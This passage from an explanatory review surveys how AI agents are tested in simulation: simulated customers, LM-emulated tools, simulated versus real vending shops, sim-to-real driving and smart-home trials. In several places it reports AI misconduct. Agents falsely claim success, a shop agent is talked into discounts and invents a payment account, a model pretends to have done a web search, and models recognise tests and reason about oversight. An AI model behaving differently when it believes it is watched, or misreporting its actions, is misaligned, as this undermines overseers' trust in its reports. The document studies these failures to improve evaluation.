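Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels.

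Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be a statistical artefact. The researchers classified tasks as hardest if they had failed five simulated runs in a row, but a task that succeeds in 20% of such runs will still fail five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Some of these tasks would probably have succeeded in a fresh set of simulated runs. This doesn't explain the gap on the moderate tasks, where the success rate in fresh runs should move towards the average for all the shop tasks, about 68%, and so further from the result with people. However, there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could greatly affect the results.

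The same agent's success rate also varied with the user's dialect. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% is about right for the first group but more than 10 percentage points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates for the two dialects were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

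Failures with people also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, through ambiguous requests, misunderstandings or doing only part of the task. Some of this difference may come from the study's design, because the participants were acting out somebody else's request, and a real customer is less likely to forget what they wanted. But real customers do misread questions, and an agent tested only in simulation seldom has to deal with that.

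In a broader comparison, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer across all 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The researchers divide the differences into how simulated customers behave and how they judge the service.

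| What they compared | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Style | 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages used polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's |
| Sharing information | Models often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, while people gave less |
| Clarification | GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, compared with 7.3% for people |
| Reaction to problems | Some people complained that the service was ridiculous, while models politely tried another approach |
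| Judgment of the service | GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did |

The score for a behaviour is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. For polite wording, GPT-4o would get 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The User-Sim Index averages four behavioural scores with one for the agent's success rate and one for the customer's ratings. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

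A simulated customer can sound unlike a person and still predict the agent's success rate fairly well. GPT-4o, playing the customer, scored 31.5 for style, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. Making a simulated customer sound more human can make the prediction worse. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on how people had behaved, some of its behaviour became more like theirs, but the average gap in success rates on the 50 tasks they tried grew from 18 to 29 points.

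The checker and the human customers often disagreed. Of the conversations the checker failed, the customers considered 70.6% successes, and of those it passed, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues mostly blame the checker, which accepts only one final database and can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. That criticism is partly right, but the customers couldn't see the database. If an agent falsely says it has changed a flight, the customer may leave satisfied even though failing the run is correct.

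The researchers still recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with human customers to check whether the agents' ranking holds. This seems a sensible use of a limited budget, especially if the team also tries several models as the simulated customer.

### When a language model plays the tools

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2024) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind. GPT-4 read the descriptions of tools, such as one for managing a bank account, and wrote a plausible result for every call, so the researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could really happen. That rate is good enough for finding problems to investigate, but not for concluding that an agent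 is safe.

No single method has replaced ToolEmu. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides today's automatically built test environments into two kinds. One consists of explicit rules, usually code, and the other uses a neural network to generate responses, including video in some robot simulators. The survey finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct but have done much less work on its fidelity.

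*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models predict the results of tool calls, using 400 calls from 167 software environments, such as systems for managing investments or equipment loans. Each of seven models received the environment's complete state before the call, the call and the tool's code, then predicted the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers.

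| What the call really changes | Models' success in predicting the new state |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the call fails | 100% |
| Nothing, although the call succeeds | 99–100% |
| One value | 36–72% |
| Three values | 24–36% |
| Five values | 0–4% |
| Seven to twelve values | 4–28% |

The models did somewhat better on the largest changes because many of those were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

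Simulating a tool's effect on the database state is harder than simulating its reply, and the agent sees only the reply. On tool calls that changed at least three values, four of the models produced exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where their predicted state was wrong. An agent could then read "equipment returned", with no sign of an error, carry on correctly and fail ten steps later because the simulated database still lists the equipment as out on loan.

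These scores somewhat exaggerate the practical harm, because one wrong value makes the whole state count as wrong. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes involved values set only when the code runs, such as the current time. No model could have predicted these values, and a timestamp that is off by half a minute often won't matter. The models also left out newly created records, such as an entry in a log, and invented plausible values that were nowhere in the code.

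Silent acceptance can also occur when a model simulates the tools. All seven models left the state unchanged on the 20 failing calls in the test, but at least one reply was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had scheduled a workout when the real tool had returned an error. An agent would have received a false report of success. Testers inject such reports on purpose, but nobody would have planned or recorded this one. Twenty calls are too few to estimate how often this happens.

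Models can also be too strict, which can cause false alarms. When a call added three wildlife sightings, the real code accepted all of them, but four models rejected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three models rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75.

Training helped only a little. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the state was correct on 45.3% of all calls, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. It got 2% right on calls that changed five values. This was the easy version of the task, since the models had the tool's code and an accurate starting state. ToolEmu worked from descriptions instead of code, and in a long test any error in one predicted state carries over to the next call.

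The obvious remedy is to run real code wherever possible and use a model only for the rest. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They wanted to see how a new model would handle coding work that an older one had done for the company's employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harm they were trying to predict, so they had GPT-5.4 play the tools, with four aids:

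- the record of the original work, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The replies therefore looked real to that judge, which the researchers had used while tuning the simulator, but they may still have been wrong. *EnvSimBench* gives good reason to assess realism and correctness separately.

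### A simulated shop and a real one

Few agents have done the same kind of job in simulation and in reality, and one of the best-known examples is running a shop. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* in 2025. In it, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a small daily fee. It orders stock by email and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula uses prices, the season and the weather to calculate how much customers buy.

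Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely between runs, and in the worst one it sold nothing.

Andon Labs then helped Anthropic run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's chat system for about a month, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts and free items, and Claude sold metal cubes for less than the shop had paid. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

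*Vending-Bench* could not have revealed the first of these problems because it simulated customers with a formula, so they couldn't ask for a discount or claim that a colleague had received one. In τ-bench's terms, the simulated shop had tools and a checker but no simulated user to talk to the agent.

Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, in which newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another agent acted as their manager. The shop largely stopped losing money, although employees could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Andon Labs also revised the simulation, adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds in *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), partly because of what had happened in real shops.

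The two shops used different models, products and starting budgets, and Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran the real shop and enjoyed testing its limits. The profit in one and the loss in the other are therefore a poor measure of the gap between simulated and real performance. The comparison is more useful for identifying what the simulation left out. The second phase changed the models, tools and management together, so we can't tell which change made the shop profitable.

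### When the agent recognises a test

Even a test that simulates customers and tools accurately can mislead if the agent recognises it as a test and behaves differently. For example, the agent might follow the rules carefully when it appears to be monitored and take shortcuts otherwise. A pass would then correctly show how the agent behaves in tests, but not how it behaves with real customers.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using transcripts from GPT-5.2. First, they asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. Second, a monitoring model searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would deceive people or break rules. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about how somebody oversees the model's work.

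| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first measure shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so while working. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Recognising the test probably does no harm in a mathematics problem, because the model has little reason to give a different answer, but it matters much more in a test of honesty.

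The other two measures more closely reflect what the model was doing, but they depend on its written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. None of the three directly measures how much the behaviour changed. To measure that, a team would need to compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without the clues.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way to remove the clues is to use messages from real users instead of invented ones. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave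 after release. Once it was released, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with it and compared the results with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. On all three measures of recognition, the rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, much closer than the rates in the conventional tests had been.

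The forecasts correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84% of cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, forecasts from real conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

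Predicting the actual rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast of no change would probably correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their method with a forecast of no change. Their method was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. However, it was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful.

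The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A team that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The users' messages then came from the same source in the simulation and in deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulator. Most of the largest errors came from there. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, but the simulation produced a 21-fold error even with real users, real requests and the right model. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replies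 differed from the software that serves customers, and they have since corrected it.

The method can find only failures that the sampled conversations trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist yet, and a company launching its first agent has no past conversations to sample. The study left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary ChatGPT use.

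Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones, with some loss of accuracy. When the study used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

The method's main limitation for an agent that books flights is that it tests only one reply. Everything the customer wrote before that reply is real, but it was written in response to the older model. If the new agent asks a different question, the original customer isn't there to answer it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating further turns, but they counted bad replies, not completed bookings. Testing whether an agent can complete a booking still requires someone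 to play the customer until the end.

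## Comparing one simulator with another

When Seshadri and colleagues swapped one simulated customer for another, the same agent's success rate changed by almost nine percentage points. A team can make this kind of comparison deliberately by running each scenario in two or more simulators, checking the same property in each, and studying the scenarios where the verdicts differ. At least one verdict must be wrong in each of these scenarios, so the team can identify results to distrust without using a real robot.

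Most of the evidence comes from automated driving, where several simulators, including CARLA and BeamNG, can simulate the same road. BeamNG models vehicle physics in detail.

### When one simulator disagrees with itself

A test is flaky if its verdict changes from run to run even though nobody has changed anything. Flaky tests can make two simulators appear to disagree when they don't. For example, if a scenario fails in 30% of runs in each simulator, one run from each will give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

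Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator, driving program and scenario, and ran each test ten times. For four of the combinations, they scored four requirements separately, including staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

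| Simulator and driving program | Tests whose verdict changed, depending on the requirement |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 4–16% |
| CARLA with Pylot | 0–6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 0–40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, in traffic | 22–74% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, alone on a single-lane road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so a team can't look up how flaky a simulator is and assume its own tests will be equally flaky.

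A single run can miss many failures. In BeamNG with traffic, the car strayed out of its lane in 669 tests when each test was run ten times, and in 240 when each was run once. The study's largest difference, 888 failing tests with ten runs against 122 with one, is harder to believe because only about 16% of tests in that setup changed verdict between runs. Most of the 888 should therefore have failed on a single run too.

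Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) left out the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. But when Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with varying results, they found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 looked like ordinary driving that could end in a pass or a failure. In one of these, the car narrowly avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another. Such a result is a reason to investigate the agent, so the team should keep the test and record how many of the ten runs failed.

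A simulator can produce the same result every time and still be inaccurate. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, which is faster and less realistic.

### Failures that recur in another simulator

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, proposed using two general-purpose simulators as "digital siblings", because few companies can afford a detailed replica of their own vehicle. They generated difficult roads separately in BeamNG and in Udacity, a simulator built for teaching, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They reported a failure only if it occurred in both simulators. The pair predicted the failures of a simulated 1:16-scale electric car better than either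 simulator alone. Because this reference car was itself simulated, the study doesn't show how well the pair would predict a real car's failures.

Digital siblings can waste hours of searching, because each search runs in one simulator and may refine roads that fail only there. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use two simulators in the same search. Their tool, MultiSim, starts with random roads and runs each one in both simulators. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, by similar distances, then recombines and alters those roads to create the next set.

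They call a failure simulator-agnostic if the driving program also fails on the same road in a different simulator with equivalent capabilities. To test this, they reran a sample of the failures five times each in a simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as simulator-agnostic only if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the lane centre in all five reruns.

The researchers tested three lane-keeping programs with BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found recurred, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches. The check was stricter for the single-simulator failures, which had to recur in every rerun in both of the other simulators.

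The best pair of simulators depended on the program. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures recurred for one program and 98% for another, but only about 25% for the third, TCP, which uses a planned path as well as the camera image. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% recurred for TCP but only 55% for the first program. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suggest that BeamNG and Donkey differ in their vehicle physics while BeamNG and Udacity differ in how they draw the scene, so each pair exposes different faults. They didn't test this explanation, and Donkey and Udacity actually use the same game engine and the same type of physics.

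The 99% may also be too high. Failures from BeamNG and Donkey counted as confirmed only if they recurred in Udacity, where the simulated car couldn't steer as sharply. A car that steers badly will fail on many winding roads, so many of those failures will recur.

Using two simulators didn't always uncover more real defects. For the first program, a search in Udacity alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best pair of simulators, but it also produced many failures that didn't recur. The main benefit of using two simulators in that case was that engineers would spend less time on false alarms.

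A cluster of disagreements between simulators can also show a team where the limit of the agent's ability lies. A model trained to predict the disagreements placed most of them between the roads where the car failed and those where it passed. Near that limit, a small difference in steering or rendering is enough to change the result.

### Pairing a fast simulator with a detailed one

MultiSim reran only failures, while *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) also examined some passes. *SimFusion* paired a fast, low-fidelity simulator with a slower, high-fidelity one. The fast simulator gives the driving program the exact positions of nearby objects instead of sensor data and moves the car with a simple formula. These simplifications make a test 1.8 to 4 times faster.

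With the detailed simulator as the reference, the fast one can be wrong in two ways:

- It reports a failure that doesn't occur in the detailed simulator, so the search pursues a false alarm.
- It passes a scenario that fails in the detailed simulator, so the search overlooks a failure. *SimFusion* treats this as the more serious error.

The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The scenarios included a pedestrian crossing in front of the car and a slower vehicle cutting in. The verdicts from the two kinds of simulator matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other.

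These rates are misleading because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the paper's text, the fast simulators mostly missed failures, but the accuracy figures in a footnote imply that they mostly raised false alarms. Either way, they caught at most about a quarter of the failures that occurred in the detailed simulators. Two simulators can therefore agree on most scenarios even when one misses most of the other's failures.

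SimFusion tries to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario before running it. It trains a classifier on the paired runs, using only the scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and how far away the pedestrian is when she starts to cross. SimFusion runs the scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

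In the same time, SimFusion found an average of 156 failures per search, compared with 74 for a search that used only the detailed simulator. The detailed simulator confirmed all of these failures. SimFusion needed 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator during the search, although collecting the paired runs for training took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini alone.

The paper credits the classifier for this improvement, but its figures suggest a smaller role. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Most of the gain over testing with the detailed simulator alone therefore came from adding a fast simulator.

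The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator alone and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of these passes turned out to be failures, as did 16% in FrenetiX's highway scenario. Missing these failures is acceptable when a team is looking for bugs, since the search found more of them overall. But the passes would be poor evidence for releasing a car, because about one in five or six was wrong even when checked only against another simulator.

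### What agreement can establish

If the car leaves the road in two simulators with different physics, a quirk of one simulator is probably not the cause, so engineers have good reason to check the agent first. A pass in both simulators is weaker evidence, because both may leave out whatever would have caused a failure. In the constructed example, any other simulator that attached boxes from 5 cm away would also pass the off-centre grasp.

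The value of a second simulator depends on whether it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose each simulator passes 10% of the scenarios that fail on the real system. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of these scenarios. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share that each simulator misses and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means that they are independent, and 1 means that the simulators miss exactly the same failures. At 0.8, the share is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09, or 8.2%. The second simulator then catches only 18% of the failures that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

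The effect also depends on how the team combines the verdicts.

| When the team reports a failure | Real failures missed, independent misses | Real failures missed, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails the run (no second simulator) | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two simulators fails the run | 1% | 8.2% |
| Both simulators fail the run | 19% | 11.8% |

Digital siblings and MultiSim both use the rule in the last row. The rule removes false alarms, which suits debugging, but misses more real failures than a single simulator would. A team deciding whether an agent is safe should take a failure in either simulator seriously and accept the extra false alarms.

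A low rate of disagreement is also hard to interpret. If the two simulators missed failures independently, they would disagree on 18% of the real failures. If their misses had a correlation of 0.8, a value assumed for this example, they would disagree on only 3.6%, so simulators that share more flaws look more consistent. If a second simulator never disagrees with the first, as happened in one smart-home study, both may be accurate or both may miss the same failures. To measure the correlation, a team needs a set of real failures to run in both simulators.

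### Choosing the simulators and reporting the result

A second simulator is most useful if it works differently from the first. It should have a different physics engine and, ideally, a different way of handling time. If both simulators pause while the agent deliberates, both will pass a car that would brake too late on the road. Simulators with different names can still work alike, as Donkey and Udacity do. The success checker also needs attention, because a phantom success will pass in both simulators if they use the same faulty rule.

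The scenario still has to be the same in each simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco matched the look of the road in all three simulators and ran them all at 20 frames per second. Before searching for failures, they ran each driving program ten times on each of 16 simple roads in every simulator to check that it could drive there at all. TCP had at first failed consistently in all three, so they retrained it on data from those simulators. Retraining made the comparison possible, but a team that retrains its agent for the simulators is no longer testing the version it will deploy.

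Each scenario needs several runs in each simulator. If the agent fails one of ten runs in the first simulator and nine of ten in the second, the simulators almost certainly differ. A difference of four failures versus six could easily be due to chance.

The report should then give disagreements their own category. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scenarios, 860 pass in both simulators, 40 fail in both and 100 get different verdicts. The agreed pass rate is 86%, and the team abstains on the 10% where the simulators disagree. Leaving out the abstentions would raise the pass rate to nearly 96%. Counting them all as detected failures would be just as misleading, because two simulators that disagreed about everything would then seem to catch every failure.

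Those 100 scenarios are good candidates if a team can do only a few runs on the real system. The team should also run a random sample of the 860 scenarios that passed in both simulators, since any failure that both simulators miss will be among those 860.

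## Pairing each simulated run with a real one

A failure that every simulator misses will show up only on the real system. The most direct way to look for one is a matched trial, in which a team runs the same scenario once in simulation and once on the real system, then scores both runs for the same property. Before either run, the team has to settle four things. For the constructed arm, they might be:

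- the scenario: the same box in the same spot on the table, handled by the same version of the agent
- the property: the box rests on the shelf and the gripper has let go
- the moment of reading: five seconds after the gripper opens
- the instrument that judges the real run: a camera above the shelf, which does not rely on the agent's beliefs or the motor controller's "done"

If the team leaves one of these undecided, the two verdicts can differ for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Someone could also look at the results first and then choose the reading time that makes the simulator look best.

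### False clearance risk and verdict fidelity

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two rates for matched trials. If V_s is the simulated verdict and V_r the real one, then

verdict fidelity = P(V_s = V_r)

false clearance risk = P(V_r = fail | V_s = pass).

Verdict fidelity is the probability that the simulated and real verdicts agree. False clearance risk is the probability of a real failure given a simulated pass, which is what a team needs to know when it has only the simulated result. Both can be high at once. Suppose a team runs 100 very hard scenarios in simulation and in reality, and 90 fail in both, five pass in both and five pass only in simulation. Verdict fidelity is 95%, but false clearance risk is 50%, because five of the ten simulated passes were real failures.

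A trial can also end without a usable verdict, for example because the camera was blocked or a log is incomplete. Suppose the simulator passes 100 runs, but in the matching real runs the camera fails 30 times and the agent fails in seven of the other 70. The measured risk is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Counting the 30 missing results as agreement with the simulator would lower it to 7%, although their outcomes are unknown. If the agent had failed in all 30, the true figure would be 37%. Missing results are also rarely a random sample. If the camera works poorly at dusk, more results will be missing from dusk runs, when the agent may also do worse.

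Zhan and colleagues therefore record such a trial as no decision. They leave it out of both rates but publish the number of no-decision trials. Without that count, a team could get near-perfect agreement by dropping every run that was hard to measure. The number of simulated passes also matters, because a simulator that passes almost nothing can have a very low false clearance risk and still be useless.

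### One light switch, four verdicts

Three researchers from Imperial College London and one independent researcher paired simulated runs with runs in a live home. The home used Home Assistant, a program that controls smart devices. The simulator was SimuHome, which developers use to test smart-home agents. In the main set of light trials, a fixed plan switched a smart light on or off and read the result after a chosen delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds. The plan passed all 240 trials in SimuHome.

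The researchers used a camera to determine whether the real lights were on or off, after checking that its readings could distinguish the two. At the start of a session, they compared the median brightness of five settled frames with the light on and five with it off. The difference had to be at least 10 units and at least 20 times the ordinary variation between frames. They then set the midpoint between the two medians as the threshold between on and off. When a session used several lights, switching one light had to change another light's reading by less than half as much as switching that other light did.

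Daylight made this check hard to pass. One early session failed at dusk because the camera couldn't tell two lights apart, and another failed at midday because the lights looked too similar on and off. The researchers discarded both sessions.

In the valid sessions, the same 240 trials gave four different results.

| Property | What it asks | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|---|
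| Completion | Did the home's software show the command as complete at the read set for that check? | 240 |
| Reported state | Did the software list the light in its new state after the chosen delay? | 20 |
| Observed effect | Did the camera show the new state after the chosen delay? | 42 |
| Settled effect | Was the light in its new state once everything had settled? | 0 |

One run can produce several differing but correct verdicts because switching off a light takes time. Suppose the plan sends "off" and reads the result 0.1 seconds later. The command returns before the software has updated its record, so completion fails. At 0.1 seconds the record shows "off", so the reported state passes. But the lamp is still fading and the camera reading is above the midpoint, so the observed effect fails. A few seconds later the room is dark and the settled effect passes.

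The observed effect failed only when a light was being switched off, at delays of up to 0.25 seconds. In a pilot with one light, the simulator passed all five "off" trials read at 0.1 seconds, but the camera showed the light still on in all five. The reported state failed only at the shortest delay, so for a fraction of a second the software could list a light as off while it was still glowing.

The timing of a measurement can affect the result inside a simulator too. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome result in which waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success rate with gradual light changes from 44% to 62%.

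The researchers chose lights because a failure would be harmless, and a lamp that stays on for an extra quarter of a second does no harm. The delay matters more if the agent acts on the reading. An agent that checks too early may start a recovery branch for an action that is working, or trust a record that shows a change the device hasn't made yet. The record can also be far out of date. In the two clearest tests, the home's software still listed a television's old state at least 160 seconds after someone switched it on by other means. If the device were a space heater on a smart plug, that record might be the agent's only information about its state.

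### How much 240 trials can support

The 42 failures of the observed effect give a false clearance risk of 17.5%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 13% to 23%. For the reported state, 20 failures give 8.3%, with an interval of about 5% to 13%.

The true failure rate can be above zero even when 240 trials produce no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 240 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 1.5%, so the interval for the settled effect runs from zero to 1.5%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand by the same standard, a team would need about 3,700 trials without a failure.

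These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every trial as independent. The 240 trials used two lights in one home, and a slow lamp will be slow every time. In a later set of eight sessions with 12 trials each, six produced the same 12 outcomes, so repeating those trials added much less information than the same number of independent trials would have.

The 17.5% also depends on which delays the researchers chose. With more trials at 0.1 seconds it would have been higher, and with none below half a second it might have been zero. It describes this set of tests rather than how often smart lights fail. Because SimuHome passed every trial, verdict fidelity here is just 100% minus the false clearance risk, or 82.5% for the observed effect, and the study can't show how often the simulator raises false alarms.

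### Forecasting which passes will fail

Running a matched trial for every simulated pass would defeat the purpose of simulation. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested whether failures measured on some devices could predict failures elsewhere in the same home. They grouped their earlier trials by property, by kind of task and by details such as whether the light was going on or off. If k of the n passes in a group had failed in reality, they set the forecast risk at

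(k + ½) / (n + 1).

Adding 0.5 to the failure count keeps the forecast above zero. A group with no failures in 20 trials gets a forecast of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The risk profile was locked before the test so that it could not be adjusted to fit the results.

The test used a task that had not yet been measured on real devices, in which opening or closing a door triggers a sensor that controls a lamp. The simulated passes came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, so this part of the study tests a more realistic stand-in than SimuHome. The observed effect failed in 7 of 36 trials run over three sessions under natural light, and in 31 of 96 later trials run over eight sessions on a single day, with curtains to control the light. The settled effect did not fail in any trial.

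The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). A lower score is better. These are the scores for the observed effect.

| Forecast | Three sessions, natural light | Eight sessions, controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Path-only: failure rate for the kind of task and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
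| Per-device lookup: how long each device takes to switch on or off | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The risk profile beat the path-only forecast in all 11 sessions, but path-only was a weak baseline. A forecaster who knew the overall failure rate in advance and gave it for every trial would have scored 0.157 in the first group, slightly better than path-only, and 0.219 in the second, slightly worse.

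The per-device lookup is the more serious alternative to the risk profile, which it beat in seven of the eight controlled sessions. The profile scored better in the three sessions under natural light, but that is too few to rule out chance. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a lookup works best when conditions stay the same, while a profile may work better when they change. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it properly. A team with one stable installation should probably start by timing its own devices.

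### When the agent chooses the actions

A fixed plan takes the same actions in simulation and in the real home, but a language-model agent may not. If the agent turns on the lamp in simulation but does nothing in the real home, the pair is of little use for judging the simulator. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculated rates only for agents that carried out the intended action in at least 80% of their runs.

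An agent that plans before acting met this requirement in all 32 of its trials in the real home. Its results resembled those of the fixed plan, with 32 failures on completion, 4 on reported state, 12 on observed effect and none once settled. It failed every completion check because it read the software's record immediately, before the update. An agent of the ReAct type, the design compared with BT-Agent earlier, finished its turn later and read the updated record. The simulator and the light were the same in both cases, so part of the mismatch depends on when the agent reads the record.

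The researchers got no rates from the ReAct agent, however. In each of two sessions, it carried out the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials, took a different action in six and did nothing in three. In simulation, the researchers' own two agent programs, running on a local model, matched the intended actions in 52% to 88% of runs, depending on the program and the simulator. With the same model, Hermes, a publicly released agent program, matched them in every run. So did the ReAct agent once the researchers switched it to a larger commercial model. That switch also changed the provider and the serving software, so it's unclear which change helped.

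### A second simulator and two more buildings

For 160 of the light trials, the researchers worked out what result another smart-home simulator, S5-HES, would have given. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not give a result for the 40 trials read at 0.05 seconds. Its results matched SimuHome's in all of the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had shown a failure.

Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk for the observed effect from 30 in 160 (18.8%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%). The rate fell only because a quarter of the trials dropped out, since S5-HES detected no failures.

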